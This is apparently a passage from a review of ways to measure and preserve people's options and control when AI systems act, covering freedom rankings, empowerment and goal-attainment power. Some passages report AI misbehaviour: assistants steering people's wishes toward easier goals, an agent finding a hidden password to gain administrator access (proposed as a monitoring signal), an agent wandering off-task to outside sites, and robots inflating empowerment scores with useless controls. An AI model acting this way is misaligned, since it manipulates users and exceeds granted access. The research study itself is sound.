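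Foster traces the trouble to anonymity by weakening the other two axioms and finding that the rankings they allow still don't depend on what the options are. If monotonicity requires only that adding a second option not reduce freedom, the axioms allow just one more ranking, in which all sets are equally free. If we also drop the more doubtful half of independence, which says that removing a shared option from two sets preserves their order, the axioms allow rankings that count options only up to some number $k$. With $k=4$, for example, Ann's untouched corridor and the cluttered one are equally free.

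Foster reads the theorem as a result about ignorance. Someone who can't tell good options from bad has little to judge by except how many there are. This complicates the practical case for options, because a robot that knew nothing about what people want would be in that position. But in practice a robot knows at least that people prefer fresh apples to rotten ones.

### What people say about freedom

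Ferreira and colleagues tested these ideas on 4,902 people in ten countries. Each participant compared the hospitals available to two identical patients under different insurance plans. The hospitals had ratings out of 100 for staff and for comfort, and did not differ in any way that affected the patients' overall health. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered.

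Participants' answers about freedom fitted size-based rules in 68 per cent of cases, but their answers about the better plan did so in only 16 per cent. In one comparison, similar to the clutter case, both patients could use two good hospitals, and one could also use a third, rated 20 and 30 on the two counts. Fifty-five per cent of participants thought the third hospital gave that patient more freedom, but only 25 per cent thought it made the plan better, and 28 per cent thought it made the plan worse. Participants were split on anonymity. When each patient had one hospital, rated 80 on both counts for one patient and 60 for the other, 55 per cent said the two were equally free, while 42 per cent said the patient with the better hospital had more freedom.

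The survey also supports the view that options have value of their own. Eighty-five per cent of participants at least once preferred the plan they thought gave more freedom, even though they judged its best hospital to be no better than the other plan's. However, they were judging for strangers, and were always asked about freedom before they judged the plans overall. Ferreira and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory experiment in which people valued a menu less than the best item on it, and attribute this to fear of choosing badly.

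### Quality and variety

Most replies to Pattanaik and Xu drop anonymity and use some information about the options. The table applies several of them to Ann's corridor. It omits the gamble, which ties with leaving her alone on every rule as long as we value room A at its average of 6.

| How to rank option sets | Result for Ann | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Clutter (7), leave alone (4), funnel (1) | A list of options |
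| Best option | Funnel (10), leave alone (6), clutter (5) | Ann's preferences |
| Total worth of the options | Leave alone (11), funnel (10), clutter (5) | A figure for each option |
| Number of dissimilar options | Leave alone (3), clutter (2), funnel (1) | A standard of similarity |
| Agreement of all reasonable preferences | Leave alone above clutter, funnel unranked | A list of reasonable preferences |

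The standard approach in economics is to rank sets by their best option, which leads back to expected return and ranks the funnel first. Some economists combine this with counting the options. Putting quality first and using number only to break ties gives the order funnel, leave alone, clutter, while putting number first reverses it. A more cautious rule ranks two sets only when quality and number agree, but here they disagree on all three pairs, so it gives no ranking.

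Averaging quality and number can reverse the ranking of two sets of options when the same option is added to both. In Foster's example, one set scores 7 for quality and 3 for number, while another scores 5 and 4, so the first is ahead with an average of 5 to 4.5. Adding a new option with a quality of 8 to both sets changes the scores to 8 and 4 for the first and 8 and 5 for the second. The second set is now ahead, with an average of 6.5 to 6.

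Adding up the values of the options is the only rule in the table that ranks leaving Ann alone first and the funnel second. Foster suggests it as a natural extension of the theorem. But it requires a value for every room, which is more than expected return requires, and many poor rooms can still outweigh a good one. For example, twelve rooms worth 1 each would score higher than the untouched corridor.

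Diversity rules count an additional option only if it differs enough from the existing ones. If the empty rooms are all alike, the clutter reduces Ann's distinct options from three to two. Economists have proposed several competing measures of similarity, and Ferreira and colleagues avoided choosing between them by using hospitals that were obviously alike or obviously different. Similarity made little difference to their participants. Adding a hospital much like the others increased freedom according to 73 per cent, and adding a clearly different one did so according to 75 per cent.

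Under the last rule in the table, one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference a person might reasonably have. Suppose Ann might reasonably prefer A, or might prefer B even to the improved A. The clutter is then worse than leaving her alone, because it takes A away and adds nothing that either preference favours. The funnel is better under one preference and worse under the other, so the rule doesn't rank it against leaving her alone. The rule becomes the best-option rule if only one preference is reasonable. If every preference is reasonable, one set offers more freedom than another only if it contains everything in the other and more.

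The economist Kenneth Arrow completed the ranking by giving each preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option across preferences. The calculation with $p$ at the end of the last section is an example. A designer who adopts Arrow's version is therefore maximising expected return under uncertainty, and no longer treats options as valuable in themselves.

### Leaving tasks startable

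Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give their acting agent a reward for leaving other agents able to start their tasks. In reinforcement learning, an option is a reusable skill. It consists of a set of states in which an agent can start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be a collection of such starting sets $I$, and let $P(I)$ be the probability that the next agent will attempt the matching task. On the acting agent's final step, which takes it to state $s'$, its reward becomes

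$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{I \in \mathcal{O}} P(I)\,\mathbf{1}[s' \in I]$$

The last factor is 1 if the task can start in $s'$ and 0 otherwise. When all tasks are equally likely, the added term is proportional to the number of tasks that others can start.

In their experiment, a mail room opens with a key. The acting agent fetches a package and then leaves the key in one of three storage places, losing 1 for every step. Five other agents may want a package later, but some of them can't enter every room. With $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=1$, the acting agent leaves the key in the nearest place, where only two of them can get it. With $\alpha_2=5$, it chooses a room that four can enter. With $\alpha_2=25$, it walks to a distant common area that all five can use.

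The weight $\alpha_2$ determines how many steps the acting agent will take to give another agent access. Each of the five agents is equally likely to come next, so, ignoring discounting, giving one more agent access is worth a fifth of $\alpha_2$, or one step at a weight of 5 and five steps at a weight of 25. At the middle setting, the acting agent leaves out the fifth agent because reaching the common area takes more steps than that agent's access is worth.

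The same key in the same place is an option for some agents but not others. Writers on the capability approach use the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn a resource into something she can do or be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A designer who knows these conditions can include them in the starting sets.

An agent that can start a task may still be unable to finish it. If the starting sets depend only on where the key is, the acting agent earns its full reward even if it has emptied the mail room. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that multiplies each startable task by its value in the final state, but this requires the value functions that the simpler term avoided. A designer can also give a task a negative weight. In their example, a negative weight on the task of a deer that would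 eat the vegetables leads the acting agent to build a fence.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) reward a helper for the number of states that another agent can reach in the future. This method needs no list of tasks, and the helper doesn't have to know the other agent's goal, because an agent that can reach more states is more likely to be able to reach the one it wants. Yang and colleagues note that this number is simpler to calculate than empowerment because it depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions.

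### When the machine's own abilities are a fair guide

Two well-known penalties for side effects also concern options, but the options belong to the machine. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, averages the machine's losses over all possible states $x$ in a set $S$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the machine can get from $s$ to $x$, and $s_t$ and $s'_t$ are again the actual and baseline states. Without discounting, $R$ is 1 if the machine can be sure of reaching $x$ and 0 if it can never reach it. Suppose a room has 100 possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and the vase is intact in 50 of them. Breaking the vase puts those 50 out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5.

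Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the machine a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalise it, up to a scaling factor, by

$$\sum_i \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \,\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the machine could expect under the $i$-th reward function if it took action $a$ and then pursued that reward, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that randomly selected reward functions were enough to make an agent avoid side effects in some simple problems. A later version used a single learned reward function and worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment.

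Neither penalty needs any information about other people, and sometimes this does no harm. A smashed vase is lost to everyone, so a machine that keeps its own future uses of the vase open keeps other people's open too. The kitchen experiments suggest that the machine's options can stand in for another person's when the two have the same abilities, since this worked for a next cook with the machine's abilities and failed for one with an allergy. Location also matters. In the doll experiment, a machine that valued only its own future play left the doll at its own entrance, however far that was for the other five agents.

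The mail room and the corridor are harder cases for these penalties. The acting agent in the mail room can enter every room, so it loses no options by leaving the key where three of the other five can't get it. Similarly, undiscounted relative reachability doesn't penalize a robot for closing three of Ann's doors if the robot can reopen them, even though Ann can't, because the formula includes only the robot's abilities.

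Attainable utility preservation can protect others without referring to them, because it penalises the absolute difference in the machine's abilities, so gains count as well as losses. A robot that collected every master key in a building would get better at many of its auxiliary goals and be penalised for it, which gives it some reason to leave the keys with the people who use them. Relative reachability doesn't have this effect, because it counts only losses.

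### Present wishes and future goals

A robot could also avoid guesswork by doing whatever people currently intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this can reduce people's options over time. An AI system that seeks human approval for its solutions can get it by solving a difficult problem, but it is often easier to influence people until they want something simpler. People may not object, because they can feel in control when they aren't. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems should evaluate their effects on human agency separately from what people ask for.

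They give each of a person's goals a score for its contribution to long-term wellbeing and her capacity to achieve it. They count only goals that promote wellbeing. To stop a large gain on one goal from justifying the loss of another, they propose to score an action $a$ by

$$K'(a) = \sum_{i:\; f'_i \ge f_i} f'_i \;+\; \sum_{i:\; f'_i < f_i} \zeta_i\, f'_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the score of goal $i$ before the action and $f'_i$ is its score afterwards. The first sum covers goals whose scores stay the same or rise. The second covers goals whose scores fall, and the factor $\zeta_i$ is meant to penalise the fall. Another version adds up the scores of everyone the action affects. Mitelut and colleagues want to allow for the possibility that no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency.

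As written, the formula doesn't achieve this. The factor $\zeta_i$ multiplies whatever remains of a goal, so it has no effect when a goal is lost completely. If each of Ann's rooms is a goal and its worth is the score, the untouched corridor scores 11. A funnel that raised A to 12 instead of 10 would score 12 whatever $\zeta$ is, because the closed room B contributes $\zeta \times 0$. Subtracting $\zeta$ times the size of each loss would repair the formula. With $\zeta=1$, that funnel would score $12-5=7$, less than the 11 for leaving her alone. With a large enough $\zeta$, no realistic gain could justify closing room B, but the robot would then have to refuse even if Ann asked it to swap B for something much better.

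Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person repeatedly chose among four actions with the same average reward. When random outside influences changed how much the person valued each action, the person kept using all four over 10,000 steps. They then added an AI system that recommended the action it expected to be most valuable and slightly raised that action's value. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the person ended up choosing one action almost exclusively. Nudges towards the current favourite add up, whereas the random influences tend to cancel out. With a fixed limit on how far the system could change the values, the person continued to choose a variety of actions.

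The result follows fairly directly from the assumption that recommendations raise value. The person lost options only in a loose sense, since all four actions remained available throughout while the value the person placed on them changed. Neither the startable-task reward nor a count of reachable states would show a loss.

Mitelut and colleagues answer several objections. One is that respect for agency is already implicit in what people intend. They reply that people can't be relied on to notice when they lose agency. They accept that predicting effects on everyone's future goals may be computationally intractable, and suggest starting with a short list of protected freedoms based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another objection is that people have always given up some liberties for a safer and more predictable life. They largely agree, but ask who would have the authority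 to agree to this with a very powerful AI system, and whether handing over nearly all agency could ever be safe.

### What counts as one option

All these methods need a list of goals, tasks or states, and whoever draws it up decides how long it is. The clutter raises Ann's options from four to seven if every room counts, but lowers them from four to three if only the original four rooms count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues similarly note that $\mathcal{O}$ can contain only the options open at the start, so that their reward encourages the machine to preserve what others could already do. A fixed list prevents the robot from earning reward for worthless additions, but it also gives no credit for good ones. Replacing the empty room C with a new room worth 50 would count as a loss.

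Even a fixed list of options can be finer or coarser. Suppose room B contains a desk, a bed and a piano, and the designer lists working, sleeping and playing as three options. Ann then has six options instead of four. Closing B removes three of them and closing A removes only one, although she prefers A.

Counting states has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a state describes everything in the scene. If Ann can be in any of four rooms, she has four reachable states. Suppose a robot locks two rooms and gives her a lamp with three brightness settings. She now has six reachable states, one for each combination of room and lamp setting. By that count, the robot has increased her choices by half. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so its penalties also depend on how finely the programmer describes the world.

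The obvious remedy is to count options as different only if the difference matters to Ann. The lamp settings would then probably count as one option, and so would the empty rooms. But this requires some knowledge of what she cares about, and the designer may have chosen to measure options to avoid needing that knowledge. It still requires less than expected return does, because the designer doesn't need to know how much each difference matters to her.

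The gamble also makes it unclear how many options Ann has. She still has four doors and four rooms, but one of the rooms is now uncertain. She has four options if an option is a door she can open, but only three if it is a result she can be sure of getting, because no door now guarantees her anything better than 5.

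## Empowerment: how much control others have over what happens next

When we count options, we classify each outcome as one a person can or cannot bring about. Empowerment also covers outcomes she can influence without fully controlling. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it as a general measure of how well placed an animal, person or robot is. A bacterium's sugar supply, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance are very different things, but more of each lets its owner do more. Othello players use a similar idea when they favour positions that leave them more legal moves. But counting available actions can mislead, because several actions may have the same result and a single action may have different results on different occasions.

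Klyubin and colleagues dealt with both problems by treating the world as a communication channel. The agent performs a sequence of actions, and its sensors later register some result. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the result could carry about the actions:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

Here $A_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions $p$ on such sequences.

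### Reaching a room and choosing it

Mutual information also equals the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that remains once an observer learns the action. The table applies this to four versions of Ann's corridor. In each version, she picks among the available doors with equal probability, which maximizes the mutual information.

| Corridor | Uncertainty about her room (bits) | Uncertainty after learning her door (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
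|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors, each always leading to its own room | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four doors, each leading to a random room | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Four doors, each leading to its own room 70% of the time and to each other room 10% of the time | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

Counting reachable rooms gives four in every row except the second. That includes the third row, where the corridor has been rewired and Ann has no control over which room she enters. Psychologists have found that this kind of control matters to people. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) cites Martin Seligman's argument that people suffer mental health problems when their actions seem to have random results or always the same result. It also cites a study in which people performing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration.

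Klyubin and colleagues defined control by what the agent can perceive. If an agent senses only which page of a book is open, turning the page with its left hand counts as the same result as turning it with its right. If it also feels its hands move, the results differ. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if she never perceives any effect. A robot that used its own sensors to estimate Ann's empowerment could therefore credit her with control over things she would never perceive.

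### Possible control and actual behaviour

Capacity doesn't depend on how a person actually behaves, but effective empowerment does. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define it for a person with policy $\pi_H$ and a robot with policy $\pi_R$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

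Here $a_t^H$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. Each term is the information that one action carries about the future, and $\gamma$ discounts later actions. This version is easier to estimate because researchers can use recordings of what people do instead of searching through everything they might do.

The two versions can give very different values. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 possible actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks uniformly among all 100, its actions carry about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome, because it rarely picks the exceptional one. The capacity is 1 bit, which the agent can reach by choosing the exceptional action half the time.

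A more serious difficulty is that a person who pursues a given goal deterministically generates no information of this kind (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). Anyone who knew the goal and the person's policy could predict every action. Ann therefore scores zero if she always goes to A. But if an observer thinks she is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, and she goes straight to the one she wants, her choice carries 2 bits. Her corridor is the same in both calculations, so a figure for effective empowerment means little unless the researcher states whose behaviour it describes and over what range of goals.

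The choice also affects a robot's incentives. If Ann always goes to A, a robot trying to raise her effective empowerment could paint over the signs on the doors. She would then have to guess, which would raise her effective empowerment from 0 to 2 bits but lower her expected return from 6 to 2.75.

### Helping people without knowing their goals

Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders and protect themselves. Robots can't follow such laws unless they understand words like "harm", which even lawyers disagree about. They suggested that a robot instead maintain three quantities: its own empowerment, the human's empowerment, and the human's influence over the robot. They intended these as secondary guidelines for a robot with some other job to do, not as a complete account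 of ethical behaviour. One advantage is that the guidelines can give a robot a reason to act in an emergency, whereas a kill switch can only stop it.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) reward a machine assistant for a person's empowerment by adding a multiple of it to any other reward the assistant has. Their example is a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal guesses B. A robot that raises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

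In a simulated version, heavy blocks surround a person on a grid, and the assistant can move the blocks. Du and colleagues compared assistants that inferred the person's goal with one that used empowerment. The table gives results for a person who starts in the centre, over 100 trials with random goals. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Person reaches goal | Average steps |
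|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment, with no candidates | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that tried to infer the person's goal failed when they pushed a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistants no further evidence about where she wanted to go. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but the person took longer to reach her goal because it also cleared paths she didn't need.

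Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A machine copilot could override the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent of the time with one that was also rewarded for empowerment. The second copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to hover and prevent the player from landing.

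Channel capacity took too long to calculate during play, so Du and colleagues used a substitute for empowerment as the copilot's reward. They simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. This works if chance affects every state about equally. It would fail in Ann's corridor, because random doors produce as wide a spread of rooms as reliable ones.

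Myers and colleagues replaced this substitute with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. They trained one neural network to predict likely future states from the person's current action, and another to predict them without knowing the action. The difference between the two predictions indicates how much the action mattered. They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human play. In a cramped kitchen, the partner and assistant together averaged 91.3 points with this method, 39.2 when the assistant inferred rewards instead, and 5.1 when it used Du and colleagues' method. The pair averaged 69.3 when the assistant moved at random, so the two rival methods must often have hindered the partner.

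They also proved a link between effective empowerment and reward. For a person who chooses better actions more often but not always,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses well, $e$ is about 2.718, and $J$ is her expected return averaged over possible reward functions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a high average return. The proof requires a discount factor close to 1, a world in which every state is reachable, and rewards spread evenly over all states. The last condition is hard to accept for most people, who care about a few features of the world and are indifferent to nearly everything else. The guarantee also concerns an average over everything a person might want, so it doesn't protect the goal she has.

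Myers and colleagues give an example of such a conflict. A couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one for that reason. They also warn that a designer must decide whom to empower, since an assistant could just as easily be set to reduce a political opponent's empowerment. Later work found that empowering one person can reduce a bystander's control.

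### Language models as assistants and as agents

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. Such assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to find and repair the part that rests on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. For each training example, a language model estimated the likelihood of the code that actually followed, and the assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch that satisfied

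$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code so far, the next $i$ units of text are the suggestion, $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's estimate of their likelihood, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 4$, the suggestion ends before its estimated likelihood falls below one in sixteen. The reasoning is that predictable typing carries little information about the future, so the programmer loses little control if the machine does it.

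In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The assistant also made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were roughly half as long, so some participants may simply have preferred fewer, shorter suggestions. But in tests with a simulated programmer, the trained assistants led to more correct programs than untrained ones with a 10-token limit, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the benefit.

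The method doesn't measure whether the programmer ends up with more control. It relies on the fact that an action's unpredictability limits how much information it can carry. That seems adequate for routine code, but Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that take predictable actions automatically. Keleher's voter was on her way to vote for a particular candidate, and anyone who knew this could have predicted her vote. An assistant that voted for her would take over an action that was quite important, even though it had almost no effective empowerment.

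Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the effective empowerment of the AI agents themselves, to assess their general ability without writing a separate test for every task. They used pairs of neural networks much like those of Myers and colleagues, and first converted text into lists of numbers so that two descriptions of the same situation would count as similar. On three of the four kinds of website they tested, agents with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. They found no such relationship on shopping sites, perhaps because those tasks also required reasoning about prices.

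In one experiment, the estimates also rose when the agent gained access to an administrator's controls, which required a username and password that it had to find on a hidden page. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent entered valid login details and about −0.09 when it entered invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can.) Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to monitor agents that acquire more access than their designers intended.

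Control over irrelevant outcomes can raise an agent's empowerment score. The model Qwen2.5 did badly on tasks set in a copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it left the copy for outside websites, where it reached many new pages unrelated to the task. In a simulated shop, smaller models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. Their actions determined which message came back, so estimated empowerment was higher for the less capable models. Song and colleagues compare this kind of control to having several poor job offers, which may be worth less in a salary negotiation than one good offer.

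### Influence on other people's choices

Empowerment concerns what follows from a person's own actions. A related family of measures concerns how much one agent's actions change what others decide to do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agent $k$ for this influence:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\, \Big\|\, p(a^j \mid s^j)\Big]$$

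The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s next action after $k$ has acted, where $s^j$ is the part of the situation that $j$ can observe. The second averages those probabilities over the actions $k$ might have taken. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Averaged over $k$'s actions, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

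Jaques and colleagues tested this in games where agents do better as a group if they cooperate but each is tempted to be selfish. Groups that included agents with the influence reward collected more reward in total. In one game, an influential agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent could then infer from its movement that there was an apple out of sight.

In Ann's corridor, the same reward would be highest for the one action that reduces her expected return. Suppose the robot is equally likely to take any of its four actions, and Ann sees the result before choosing a door. She opens door A after three of the actions and door B after the clutter. The robot gets an influence reward of log₂ 4, or 2 bits, for the clutter and log₂ (4/3), or about 0.42 bits, for each of the others. The funnel changes her prospects more than the clutter does, but it has less influence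 on her choice because she was going to open A anyway.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent may influence another uncooperatively. They argue that this problem doesn't arise when influence works only through messages, since the listener can ignore messages that don't help it. Listeners in their experiments did tend to earn more when messages influenced them more. But this protection works only if the listener has learned whom to trust. For example, the rooms worth 6 and 5 might swap places at random each day, with a robot pointing Ann to one of them. If she follows it, its influence is 1 bit per day whether it always points to the better room or always to the worse one. If she is used to a robot that points to the better room, she may take some time to notice one that points to the worse room.

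In 2025, Selmonaj and colleagues proposed Intended Cooperation Values, which score an agent's effect on its teammates' choices by whether an action makes them more or less certain about what to do and whether it brings their preferences closer together. They divide the credit using Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over the different orders in which agents could join the group. Greater certainty can help a team by making the right move obvious, but less certainty can also help by keeping several good moves open. For example, the funnel makes Ann completely certain which door to open, but that doesn't show whether it helped her. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore compare the scores with value functions to find out which effects were beneficial.

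*MAGIC* (2026) builds a similar comparison into training. It predicts what will happen to an agent's teammates after the agent's actual action and after a substitute, while holding everyone else's actions fixed. A large difference indicates a large effect. MAGIC then filters the influence reward based on whether the team is doing better than expected at its task. This makes the reward more useful, but it also makes the reward depend on the team's goal, and a team can do well even when one of its members does badly.

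### Seven useless switches

Control over things a person doesn't care about causes the most trouble when a robot can choose which kind of control she gets. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a robot that maximises her empowerment in this situation may leave her unable to achieve anything she wants.

In one example, a person stands in a hub with four rooms around it. She wants to enter one of the rooms, but the robot doesn't know which. There are also seven switches, which are irrelevant to all her possible goals. The robot can either block the rooms and make the switches work, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. The person then has three steps to act.

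With the switches working, she can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each step. These eight choices give 8³ = 512 distinct sequences of events over three steps, so her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the rooms open, she can enter any one of the four at the first, second or third step, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, so her empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment chooses the switches, although she could attain all her possible goals with certainty if the rooms were open.

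More generally, with $N$ goals, $m$ switches and $T$ steps, the comparison is between

$$T \log_2 (m+1) \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2 (NT+1)$$

The first is larger whenever there are more switches than goals, and the gap grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps. The switches also give more empowerment if only the final state counts, as in the original definition, rather than the whole sequence of events. After three steps, the person can leave the switches in 64 different arrangements, which gives 6 bits, or finish in any of five places with the rooms open, which gives about 2.32 bits.

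In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues accepted that an animal able to produce a flash in the dark and see it would gain empowerment from this ability, whether or not the flash was useful. Counting useless abilities may be a tolerable error for an animal with a single body. It becomes more serious when an assistant controls the surroundings, because trivial things to control are usually easier to provide than valuable ones.

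### Choosing which results count

Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the calculation assumes a person who goes straight for her goal. With the rooms blocked, she keeps trying a door that won't open, and her actions have no effect, so her effective empowerment is zero. With the rooms open and all four goals equally likely, it is 2 bits. But someone who can't get into any room may start flipping switches out of boredom, which raises the score again. An interface that always sent her to the wrong room could also score 2 bits, provided each goal led to a different wrong room.

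Another reply is to restrict which features of the world count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a mathematical "sensor" $C$, which selects the parts of the state $X_t$ that an agent cares about controlling:

$$Y_t = C X_t$$

Empowerment is then the capacity of the channel from actions to $Y_t$. If the sensor records which room the person is in but not the switches, the switches add nothing to empowerment, so the robot should open the rooms. In the corridor example, a designer could also count two results as different only if they differ in value to Ann.

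| Robot's action | Empowerment if every room counts (bits) | Empowerment if only worth counts (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 2 | 1.58 |
| Gamble | 2 | 1.17 |
| Clutter | 2.81 | 1 |
| Funnel | 0 | 0 |

Leaving Ann alone now ranks first, because she can choose among results worth 6, 5 and 0, which gives log₂ 3 bits. The clutter leaves her only 5 and 0. The gamble falls below leaving her alone because room A is sometimes empty, so a result of 0 could come from A or from one of the worthless rooms. The funnel still ranks last, even though it gives her the most.

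The designer needs to know a lot about Ann to build such a sensor, which makes the method less appealing because it is meant for people whose goals are unknown. The sensor also discards differences she may care about. For example, if A held a piano and B a library, and both were worth 6, having both would count as no more control than having one.

A designer who knows less might cap the reward at Ann's original empowerment, so that the robot gains nothing by raising it further with useless things to control. The robot could still use such things to make up for a loss. For instance, it could block all four rooms and give her three light switches. In one step she could flip one switch or none, and these four options would restore her original 2 bits if every distinguishable result counts.

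Empowerment counts control over bad results the same as control over good ones, even when the sensor records worth perfectly. If the robot added a fifth door that gave Ann a painful shock, worth −10 to her, she would have four levels of worth to choose from instead of three. Her empowerment would rise from 1.58 to 2 bits, although she would never want to open that door.

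## The range of goals others could attain

The shock door raises Ann's empowerment because the calculation leaves out what she might want. A robot can't calculate her expected return, by contrast, without knowing what she does want. Goal-attainment power measures how many possible goals a person could attain if she held them, and how reliably. To calculate it, the robot needs a list of goals Ann might have, but it doesn't need to guess which one she has.

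Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose basing an AI system's objective on such a score. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour, so the system should keep a wide variety of goals within people's reach. The system still needs a model of how the world works and of how a person with a given goal would act.

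### From single goals to a score in bits

In this framework, a goal is a set of states in which the person has what she wants, such as all the states in which Ann is in room B. The capability of person $h$ to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ is

$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended and } s \notin g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

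The average is over the next state $s'$, assuming the person acts as the robot's model predicts for someone with goal $g$. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay.

The person's score raises each capability to a power $\zeta$ greater than 1, adds the results, and takes a logarithm:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Suppose Ann has four possible goals, one for being in each of the four rooms, and there is no discounting. If every door works, the sum is 4 and her score is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. If every door jams half the time and leaves her in the corridor, each goal contributes ½² = ¼ with $\zeta = 2$. The sum is then 1 and her score is 0 bits, the same as for someone with a single door that always opens. Her empowerment with the jamming doors would be 1 bit, which is also the score she would get with $\zeta = 1$.

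Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ partly for its symmetry. If every door leads to a random room, each capability is ¼ and Ann's score is log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. This is the only exponent for which she scores +2 when she alone determines the outcome, −2 when chance alone determines it, and 0 when the outcome is fixed in advance.

The preference for reliability can leave the person worse off. A robot choosing between the random corridor and one in which only the worthless room D was open would choose the second, because 0 is more than −2. Ann would get nothing in D, while a random room would be worth 2.75 to her on average.

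### Seven axioms and a dispute about neutrality

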